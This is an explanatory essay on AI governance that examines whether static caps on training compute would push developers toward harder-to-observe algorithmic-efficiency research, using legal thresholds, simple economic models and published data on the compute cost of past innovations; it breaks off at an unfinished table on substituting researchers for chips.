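# Static compute caps and the incentive to pursue less observable algorithmic efficiency

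## What a compute ceiling is and what algorithmic efficiency does to it

A static compute cap sets a limit, which does not change over time, on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. One argument against such a cap is that developers who cannot add computation will work harder on algorithms that need less of it. Outsiders can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can detect a better training method, so on this argument the cap shifts progress toward work that is harder for overseers to see.

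### Counting computation

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, while a computer feeds it data. Most of that work is simple arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Engineers measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second instead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

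An Nvidia A100 running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP, the figure cited most often in this debate, would take roughly 53,000 of these chips one week, or 5,300 chips ten weeks. Training runs never get the full top speed out of their chips, so a real run needs more chips or more time.

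Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and the company that rents out the chips can check it. It also gives some indication of what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, though particular skills improve much less smoothly as error falls.

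Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, through better architectures, better training algorithms and better use of data. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Some of the gains come after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the bill. (That cost share dates from 2024 and has probably risen, since developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning.)

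Effective compute puts the two quantities together. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with efficiency set to 1 in some reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the reference year, and efficiency then triples:

| | Reference year | After a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 |
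| Effective compute | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| FLOP needed to match the reference-year model | 10^25 | about 3.3 × 10^24 |

After a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a developer who obeys a 10^25 cap can train a model that would previously have required three times as much compute, exceeding the cap. Equivalently, a model that used to require compute right at the cap now needs only a third as much, as the bottom row shows. Using a single multiplier is a simplification, because some efficiency gains are larger in bigger training runs. For those gains, it overstates how much a developer under a low cap benefits.

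Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw training compute, but much harder to measure. That is presumably why legislators have counted raw operations.

### Three kinds of cap, and a trigger

People use "compute threshold", "limit" and "cap" for rules that work quite differently. Suppose a developer's chips can deliver 10^26 FLOP in a year.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP on any single training run stops this developer from putting more than a tenth of its yearly computation into one model. The other nine tenths remain available for experiments, including experiments on training efficiency.

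If the 10^25 FLOP cap instead covers everything the developer computes in the year, a final run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP leaves 2 × 10^24 FLOP for all the research behind it. This much tighter limit gives the developer more reason to improve algorithmic efficiency but leaves less compute for research on it.

A cap on the hardware a developer may own limits the rate of computation but not the total. Chips that deliver 10^18 useful FLOP per second reach 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days and twice that in 232. A developer can therefore make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, unless the run takes so long that the model is out of date before it is finished.

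Under a compute trigger, unlike a cap, a developer may cross the line but takes on extra duties, such as reports and safety tests. It will weigh the cost of those duties against the value of the extra computation, and a firm that expects to earn billions from a larger model will usually cross. The pressure to economise on computation is therefore probably much weaker under a trigger than under a cap, and evidence about how developers behave under triggers does not apply directly to caps.

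*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out the test runs before it. A cap on training compute counted this way limits single runs but not experiments.

### The law as it stands

The compute thresholds that legislators have enacted so far trigger obligations. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It may also argue that its model is an exception. The count is cumulative and, under Recital 111, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would have preferred to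 count only pre-training, arguing that the scaling laws describe only pre-training and that downstream firms fine-tune the same model many times.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as one indication that a model is general-purpose. They also give a firm that modifies someone else's model a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the thresholds, including the 10^25 FLOP one, where developments such as algorithmic improvements make that necessary.

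California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Developers of models above it must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, both laws place duties only on model developers, whereas California's failed SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors.

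The first threshold of this type was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety testing. It separately required reporting of large computing clusters, so hardware could also trigger an obligation. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

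No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a hard cap on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) tabulates the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code, and classes them all as triggers. None imposes duties based on the compute a model uses once it is running. The closest thing to a cap in practice is the US export controls on the chips that Chinese developers can buy.

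### The 10^25 proposal in Washington

In the autumn of 2026, a dispute arose in the United States over a federal threshold that Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, had proposed in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage independent evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

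In October Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Because the test is danger, a model could exceed 10^25 FLOP many times over without meeting it. Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

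David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the opposite objection, writing in October that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. He returned to the subject on November 30, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the cutoff at about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. The framework's financial tests partly address his complaint, since a start-up below both of them would have no obligations regardless of what it trained.

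His complaint illustrates a difficulty with any fixed threshold. As computation gets cheaper, more small firms can afford 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold covers developers it was not meant for. As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer FLOP and may fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler noted both pressures in 2024 and concluded that it is not obvious which way a threshold should move.

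Also on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors and a general pacing of the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps for this pacing, and that a regulator could block a model that passes a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He names no threshold values and would leave them to a qualified agency. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also targets capability but goes further and would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

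### Proposals for a hard cap

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed limiting training to 10^27 FLOP and the computation used to run a model to 10^20 FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a far stricter international agreement in 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and it would restrict research into more efficient training. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) outlines a treaty with several tiers of compute limit. These limits are not static, because an international commission could lower them as algorithms improve.

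If leading models do use about 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's training limit would hold the largest training runs at roughly their current size, while the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would cut them by a factor of a thousand. Algorithmic efficiency would have to triple six to seven times before a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP had the effective compute that 10^27 FLOP gives now. Efficiency gains would therefore take longer to offset the lower cap, but that cap also takes much more compute away from developers, which gives them a stronger reason to look for a substitute.

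### Background gains and induced gains

Algorithms were improving before anyone proposed a compute cap, and they would keep improving without one because every developer has a financial reason to make training cheaper. These improvements are called background gains. Induced gains are the additional improvements that happen only because a cap makes efficiency research more worthwhile.

Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency would triple over a few years without a cap but quadruple under a 10^25 cap. Effective compute at the cap would then reach 4 × 10^25, compared with 3 × 10^25 from background gains alone, so the cap is responsible for a factor of 4/3. That factor could also be less than one, because efficiency research needs compute for its experiments, and a cap that left too little for them could slow efficiency growth.

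Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as an incremental progression of techniques rather than active circumvention. That seems right for background gains, which would occur without a cap, and these are enough to make a static cap less effective over time. But forecasters could estimate their pace from past trends, and a regulator could offset them by lowering the cap. According to the incentive argument, the cap itself speeds up efficiency gains, by an amount that cannot be estimated from past trends. The argument also holds that a cap makes oversight harder. Background gains would be just as hard to observe without a cap, so this is true only if the cap draws more effort into work that outsiders cannot observe or gives developers new reasons to keep that work secret.

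A chart of falling training costs over the past decade cannot settle this, because no cap on training compute was in force then.

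## When a ceiling raises the return on efficiency research

The incentive argument grew out of a 2023 debate over whether governments should pause AI development. That September, one opponent of a pause predicted that developers would exploit loopholes in any legal definition of a "frontier" model. A project could stay legal by having fewer parameters than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and using them more efficiently. The definition would distort the direction of research in ways that are hard to predict.

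That example concerns a limit on model size. Another opponent, who wanted governments to nationalise AI development instead of pausing it, applied similar reasoning to compute limits. This critic argued that companies would keep competing during a pause, so they would look for any way to improve their models within the limit. They might split one large training run into pieces that each fall below it, or search for algorithms that need far less data and computation. The critic was confident that this search would quickly find huge gains, but declined to publish the reasoning in case it helped someone find them, so outsiders cannot assess that part of the claim.

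Developers can get around the counting rule by splitting up a training run, but a regulator can respond by adding the pieces together. If developers instead use a more efficient algorithm to stay under the cap, they comply with it however the regulator counts.

*A path to human autonomy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats very large training runs as a symptom of progress in AI and not the main cause. If a government stops them, it predicts, the engineers, researchers and chips that were going into larger language models will go into research on better algorithms. The first large run after the pause might then produce a model "thousands or millions of times more capable" than current ones. The essay concludes that pausing large runs would speed up progress toward human-level AI. To slow that progress, a government would also have to move the researchers and chips out of research, which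 would be much harder to enforce.

In *Nathan Helm-Burger's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Helm-Burger worries that explicit thresholds in legislation "will just get outdated or optimized against". Efficiency gains that would happen anyway can make a threshold outdated even if every developer ignores it. But developers optimise against a threshold only if it changes what they do, and anyone making the incentive argument needs to show that it would.

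### Two opposing effects

A cap pushes people and money toward efficiency research because it removes the main alternative, training with more compute. But efficiency multiplies compute, so any given improvement is worth less to a developer who has less compute.

A technique that raises algorithmic efficiency by 10% gives a developer training with 10^26 FLOP an extra 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Under a 10^25 FLOP cap, the same technique adds only 10^24. If discovering it costs the same either way, the capped developer gains a tenth as much effective compute per dollar spent on the research.

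So a cap may not increase efficiency research. Whether it does depends on what limits the developer's spending and how the quality of its models affects its income.

### Four outcomes from one model

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers keep the arithmetic simple and do not come from data. Effective compute is

E = A × C

where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Efficiency depends on research spending R:

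A = R^0.5

Doubling research spending therefore raises efficiency by about 41%, and quadrupling it doubles efficiency. Suppose each unit of R or C costs $1 billion and the developer starts with R = 1 and C = 2, so efficiency is 1 and effective compute is 2. This is the best way to divide $3 billion, because a little more money would add the same amount to effective compute whether it went to research or training. A cap then halves C to 1.

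Suppose the developer has a fixed budget of $3 billion for research and training and will spend all of it. It can put only $1 billion into training, so the other $2 billion goes into research. R doubles, A rises to 1.41, and E falls from 2 to 1.41, or 0.71 of its old level.

**Ample funds, with a payoff proportional to ln E.** This developer can raise as much money as it can profitably use, and every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to its income. Since ln E = 0.5 ln R + ln C, the cap reduces the second term and leaves the first alone. If income is v ln E, the developer keeps adding to research until another dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

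0.5v / R = 1, so R = v / 2

C does not appear in the answer. Research spending stays at 1 and E halves.

**Ample funds, with a payoff proportional to E^0.5.** Here each doubling of effective compute multiplies income by 1.41, so a doubling is worth more to a developer that already has a lot. Income is k × R^0.25 × C^0.5, and the developer again stops when the last research dollar only pays for itself:

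0.25k × R^(−0.75) × C^0.5 = 1

R is therefore proportional to C^(2/3). Halving C multiplies R by 0.5^(2/3), or 0.63, so the developer cuts research by more than a third, and E falls to 0.40 of its old level.

Suppose the developer must keep E at a fixed target of 2 or lose its business. With C = 1, it needs A = 2, which requires R = 4. Research spending quadruples, and total spending rises from $3 billion to $5 billion.

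| Developer's situation | R before | R after | E before | E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Ample funds, payoff ∝ ln E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ample funds, payoff ∝ E^0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Fixed target for E | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The same cap can quadruple efficiency research or cut it by more than a third. For a developer with ample funds, the direction depends on whether doubling E adds more income when E is low or when it is high. If income grows with the logarithm of E, every doubling adds the same amount and the cap doesn't change research. If income levels off as models improve, a doubling adds more when E is low, so the cap increases research. For example, if income equals some maximum minus an amount proportional to 1/E, halving C raises R by 59%.

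Changing the exponent from 0.5 changes the size of these effects but not their direction. With an exponent of 0.25, which makes research less productive, the fixed-budget developer triples its research spending and the fixed-target developer has to increase its research spending 16-fold. Research spending still doesn't change in the logarithmic case, and it still falls when the payoff is proportional to E^0.5.

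Effective compute falls in every case except the fixed target. Even the developer that doubles its research ends up with 29% less effective compute than it started with, compared with 50% less if it had kept its research unchanged. In this model, a cap can induce a lot of efficiency research and still keep capability below what a developer could reach if it were free to buy all the compute it wants.

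### Which developers resemble which case

A start-up funded by a single round has a nearly fixed budget, so a cap frees the extra money it had planned to spend on a larger run. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming a favourable 2024 rental price and excluding staff and experiments. A developer that had planned the larger run but was capped at the smaller one would therefore have about $63 million to spend on something else.

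The fixed resource can also be chips or staff. A company that can borrow freely may still have to wait for chips or compete for a small number of experienced researchers. If the cap means that training needs fewer of those chips or researchers, the company is in the same position as the start-up, with a scarce resource and fewer ways to use it.

Scaling laws suggest that a large company with easy access to capital may be closer to the logarithmic case. If each doubling of effective compute cuts an AI model's prediction error by 5%, and the developer's income rises in proportion to the reduction in error, then halving C in the economic model would raise research spending by only about 5%. Real income probably doesn't follow prediction error this neatly, because customers pay for particular skills, which can appear more suddenly.

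The payoff proportional to E^0.5 fits a developer whose investors expect most of the profit to come from systems much more capable than today's. If a cap puts those systems out of reach, investors have less reason to fund the work leading up to them. Zach Stein-Perlman describes several relevant feedback loops in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. Better models bring in revenue, attract investment and talented staff, and can speed up research when developers use them as tools. A cap that slows model improvement would weaken these loops, and efficiency research would lose some of its money, people and tools, as would the developer's other work.

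A fixed target is most likely when someone outside the cap sets the standard. If only one country imposes a cap, its developers still have to match foreign models to keep their customers. A government may also insist on matching a military rival. The incentive argument is strongest in these situations, but there is a limit to how much missing compute a developer can make up for with research. In the model, research spending has to rise with the square of the compute shortfall. A developer with half the compute it needs must spend 4 times as much on research, one with a tenth 100 times as much, and one with a thousandth a million times as much. A developer would give up the target, move abroad or lobby for repeal long before its spending reached that level.

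The shortfall grows over time. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for training has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If foreign rivals' compute kept growing at that rate while a static cap held a domestic developer's compute constant, the domestic developer would have a quarter of its rivals' compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. To keep pace through its own research alone, it would need 16 times its original research spending after one year and 256 times after two. It would need much less if it could copy efficiency gains from published work, because each doubling of efficiency gained this way would offset a halving of compute without any increase in its research spending.

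When a cap covers every competitor, competition does not necessarily lead to more efficiency research. Suppose two equal developers divide a fixed amount of revenue in proportion to their effective compute. Halving both developers' compute changes neither the ratio between them nor what either gains from a slightly better algorithm. With A = R^0.5, each finds it worthwhile to spend an eighth of the total revenue on research both before and after the cap. For efficiency research to increase in this example, something else has to change too, such as a fixed stock of chips or researchers becoming available.

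### Do developers trade scale against algorithms?

Stein-Perlman considers the idea that laboratories unable to increase training compute would focus on algorithms instead, and thinks it is probably wrong. In a footnote to the AI Impacts post he goes through three ways it might happen and finds each one implausible:

- Staff could move from increasing training compute to improving algorithms. He calls this "kind of plausible" but has a vague sense that research labour is not that interchangeable.
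- Funding could move in the same way. He doubts that laboratories are short of money in the relevant sense.
- The laboratory could have been making much less algorithmic progress than it was able to. In that case, he asks, why wasn't it making more?

He offers these brief judgements as guesses, but they address the right assumptions. His point about funding implies that large developers don't have a fixed budget, which seems reasonable for companies that can raise billions. It doesn't cover chips, though, and a developer with plenty of cash can still run short of them.

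The point about staff is harder to judge from outside. Some of the people who make large runs possible specialise in connecting thousands of chips and keeping them working when parts fail, and their skills may not transfer well to designing a better training algorithm. Some of their work also doesn't help developers do more under a cap measured in FLOP. If an engineer raises a chip from 40% to 50% of its top speed, the training run finishes sooner and costs less, but it uses just as many FLOP. Other researchers already divide their time between choosing a model's size and choosing how to train it, and they could switch easily.

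Stein-Perlman also raises the possibility that developers unable to train larger models would first make existing ones more useful to customers, and move to algorithms only once the easy product improvements ran out. He doubts that developers trade off model-building against product work very much either. But if they do, a cap could take a while to produce any additional efficiency research.

Ordinary budgeting answers his question about untapped progress. A developer with limited resources may knowingly pass over a promising line of research because scaling is a better use of the money. In the model's starting position, the last dollar spent on research adds exactly as much effective compute as the last dollar spent on training. Further efficiency gains are possible, but they cost more than getting the same increase by buying compute. When the cap rules out buying more compute, some of those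 gains become the best option available.

Scaling may crowd out uncertain projects most. Suppose $1 billion will buy either a guaranteed doubling of training compute or a 5% chance of a tenfold gain in efficiency. The efficiency project multiplies effective compute by only 1.45 on average, so a developer that can afford just one of the two will scale. Under a cap, it would fund the efficiency project instead. This is the reasoning behind the claim that developers neglect hard-to-find gains while scaling is available. It holds only if some resource is scarce, because a developer that could afford both projects, and expected both to be worth the money, would already be funding the efficiency project.

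How much efficiency remains to be found is a separate question. If efficiency follows R^0.5, the gains developers have neglected yield less per dollar than the ones they have already made. After the fixed-budget developer doubles its research, the last dollar of research adds only about a third as much effective compute as it did before the cap. On the same curve, a thousandfold improvement in efficiency would require a million times the research spending. *A path to human autonomy* must therefore assume that research on new algorithms has much better returns than this, at least once researchers move beyond current methods.

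The essay gives two reasons to expect that. It says the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is poorly suited to human-level AI, and it compares how fast animals and deep-learning systems learn, concluding that current methods are far from optimal. It also warns against extrapolating from past rates of improvement when the researcher hours and compute devoted to the search may change, particularly if AI systems start doing much of the research. The comparison with animals is some evidence that better methods exist, but it doesn't show how long people would take to find them or whether a cap would change that time much.

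Leicht takes a more pessimistic view in *Press Play To Continue*, arguing that researchers made the necessary technical breakthroughs about as early as they could have, always at the limit of what the available compute allowed. No innovation has suddenly freed developers from their dependence on infrastructure. If he is right, researchers may have overlooked few large compute-saving ideas.

However, this history comes from a period in which developers could keep adding compute, so they had more reason to look for methods that would make good use of larger future clusters than for methods that would make those clusters unnecessary. Leicht's observation is evidence against a large stock of easy, neglected gains, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined search would find under a binding cap.

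Some algorithmic improvements would also lose their value under a low cap because, as Stein-Perlman notes, they become possible, or become the best choice, only at larger scales. The four-case model does not account for this, so it overstates the return on research into these improvements.

### Natural progress and circumvention

Heim and Koessler raise a different objection while arguing that training compute is hard to game. With a given architecture and training algorithm, using less compute produces a less capable model, so a developer cannot cut compute and keep the same capability. It might, however, be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much. Better algorithms do weaken the link between compute and capability over time, which Heim and Koessler call "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts".

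Under compute triggers, most efficiency gains would be background gains. A hard cap can also make efficiency research worthwhile when it would not have paid for itself through lower costs.

Even under a cap, efficiency research takes time and often fails, whereas in the four-case model money produces efficiency immediately and with certainty. A developer facing a new cap might increase its research budget in the first month and have no efficiency gains a year later. The incentive would appear well before the research had any effect on the developer's AI models.

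Intent to get around the cap matters less than the phrase "active circumvention" suggests. If the cap leads a developer to fund research it would otherwise have skipped, any resulting gain is an induced gain, even if the developer only wanted to build the best model the law allows. A regulator would also struggle to tell such a gain from natural progress, because the same technique could come from a project started in response to the cap or from one already under way to reduce costs.

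### What each type of cap does to spare chips

In the model so far, a developer buys research with money. Much of that money goes to compute for experiments, so it matters a great deal whether the cap covers experiments too.

The developer in the earlier example, whose chips can deliver 10^26 FLOP in a year, might plan to use 6 × 10^25 FLOP for one final training run and 4 × 10^25 for experiments. A cap of 10^25 FLOP on any single run would free 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If all of that went into experiments, experiment compute would more than double, to 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

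If the 10^25 cap covers all the developer's computation for the year, it frees no compute for experiments. In the same proportions as before, the developer would have 6 × 10^24 for its final run and 4 × 10^24 for experiments. Although both rules use the same number, the developer has more than 20 times as much compute for experiments under the single-run cap.

The model gives a similar result when the two caps are set to allow the same final run. Let R now be experiment compute, in the same units as C, and let the developer start with a total of 3 units. A single-run cap of 1 leaves 2 units for research and gives E = 1.41. Under a cap of 1.5 on the total, the developer puts 1 unit into the final run and 0.5 into research, which gives E = 0.71. The developer under the total cap therefore does a quarter as much research and ends up with half the effective compute. It has no reason to shift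 toward experiments, because every FLOP it uses on them is one it can't use in the final run.

A single-run cap also makes some experiments more informative. Developers normally test ideas on small models and hope the results will hold up in a much larger run, which they have enough compute to do only once. Under the single-run cap in this example, the developer has enough compute left for nine trials at the full permitted size. It can try a new training method on a model as large as the one it intends to release, and discard the method if it doesn't work.

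A developer won't necessarily use all its spare chips for efficiency research. It could use them to serve customers, rent them out or train several specialised models, each at the cap. The surplus may also be temporary. A company that already owns its chips, or has signed a long contract for them, has to find some use for them when the cap takes effect. In later years it can buy fewer, and then research has to be worth the full cost of new hardware. Idle chips would therefore encourage efficiency research most just after a government introduced a single-run cap well below what developers were already using.

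A cap on hardware works more like a cap on total computation, since experiments and final runs compete for time on the same chips. But it also rewards developers for raising their chips' working speed from, say, 40% to 50% of the maximum, which yields a quarter more FLOP from their permitted hardware. Some of the effort that would go into algorithms under a cap on FLOP could go into such engineering instead.

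The effect of a total cap depends largely on how far researchers can get without large amounts of compute. *A path to human autonomy* holds that research, unlike large training runs, doesn't need compute in large blocks, and that a government wanting to ban all AI research would have to control access to personal computers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* holds instead that, for the most advanced work, research relies heavily on large amounts of compute, as training and inference do. If small experiments are enough, a developer under a total cap could hire more researchers with the money it saves on chips, and the search for better algorithms would continue at close to full speed. If promising ideas need testing at large scale, the additional researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

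## How much compute efficiency research itself needs

A cap can make efficiency research more attractive without leaving developers enough compute to do it. The best evidence on how much compute such research needs comes from methods that developers have already found. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Each was used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3, whose developers published a lot of detail about their methods.

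For each innovation, Barnett estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the estimates. The total for the 2017 transformer paper is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, all of it on one machine with eight chips. Where a paper gave enough detail, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second). An Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100, delivers about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

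### What past innovations cost

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute to develop. Eight of these are ways to do the same mathematics faster, with less memory or on more chips. Because the result is identical, a researcher can check the method with a few training steps instead of a full training run. Five of the nine still used a lot of hardware, with a capacity of at least 16,000 TFLOP/s, about twice what eight H100s provide.

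For the other 27, the FLOP used in the original experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year across the innovations for which Barnett could estimate it. Computing speed per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on their experiments as well as getting cheaper chips.

Barnett found that about half of these innovations would have fit under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have fit under a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

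Those caps are far tighter than the ones under discussion for training runs. None of the 36 innovations took more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would not by itself have ruled any of them out. The reported experiments behind all 36 total about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of a single 10^25 FLOP run.

The "about half" figure needs some unpacking, though. Barnett's estimates give these counts for a cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP on the experiments behind each innovation:

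| Innovations | Number | Number that fit under 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 21 |
| Same mathematics, faster or on more chips | 13 | 12 |
| All others | 23 | 9 |
| Published in 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Methods that leave the mathematics unchanged mostly save time or memory, so they do little for a developer whose limit is measured in FLOP. The other 23 innovations include nearly all those that could get more capability out of each FLOP, but only 9 of them fit, and none of the eight from 2024 do. The result for eight H100s has a similar weakness, because Barnett could estimate hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations and for none from 2024.

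Barnett calculates that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs a meaningful amount of compute will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware capacity will equal about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, but they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

### Missing costs and possible savings

Published papers rarely describe failed experiments. If failed and preliminary work took nine times as much compute as the reported experiments, the 36 innovations would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer under a yearly total cap of 10^25 FLOP, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP a year for experiments, would need almost four years to do all this work. The reported experiments alone would take it under five months. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find the real ratio.

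Barnett's figures also omit much of the compute used to confirm that a method still works in larger models, because other teams often do that later. They exclude any methods that closed developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have kept secret. They also cover only pretraining. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful product, used much less compute when Barnett wrote, so research on it may have needed less too. That may no longer be true as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

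A capped developer may be able to manage with less compute than these papers report. Leading laboratories had plenty of compute at the time, so their researchers had little reason to look for the minimum. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner, or run a small set of chips for longer. They might also work on different problems. Barnett considers it plausible that strict caps would push research toward innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small training runs, but does not model this. The count therefore shows which past projects would have exceeded a cap as they were run, but not how researchers would have adapted to one.

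### Final runs and everything else

How much a single-run cap affects research depends on how developers divide their compute between final runs and experiments. The usually cited figure, that final training runs take about a tenth, comes from an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch combined press reports of OpenAI's 2024 compute expenses with its own estimates of the cost of training the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Final runs accounted for about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion spent on research and development compute. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and other development work.

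Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether the pattern holds at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models and converted it to dollars using assumptions about chip rental prices and how fully a training run uses its chips.

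| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%.

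These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably less lopsided, because chips sit idle between experiments and during debugging, while engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If a dollar spent on experiments yields half as many FLOP as a dollar spent on a final run, then a final run that takes a tenth of the spending accounts for about 18% of the FLOP.

Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they are behind the frontier and can copy what works. A capped developer relying on others' published efficiency gains would probably still have to do a good deal of its own testing.

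The split between final runs and experiments also affects how much compute a single-run cap frees for research. In the earlier calculation, a developer with 10^26 FLOP a year spent 60% of it on a final run, so a 10^25 cap could let it more than double its experiment compute. If the final run takes only 10% of the total, it is already at 10^25 FLOP and the cap changes nothing. Even a 10^24 cap would free only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, raising experiment compute by 10%. In that case, the cap frees little compute, but the developer keeps nearly all of its research capacity.

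*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* by felipecalerof argues that limits on training runs do not directly control the speed of algorithmic progress, and prefers limits on research compute. The post treats training models to reason at length as an exception, because it would not have worked with a model the size of GPT-2, however many experiments researchers had run.

### Replacing chips with researchers

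A tighter cap, one that covers experiments too, forces a developer to do more with less experiment compute. It could hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully and design them better. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A standard formula with a constant σ, known as a CES production function, gives research effort F from experiment compute K and research labour L:

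F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labour. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits what the developer can do.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the developer starts with K = 1 and L = 1, so F is 1. A cap then cuts experiment compute to a quarter.

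| σ | F with the same staff | F with twice the staff | F with ten times the staff | Staff needed to restore F to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
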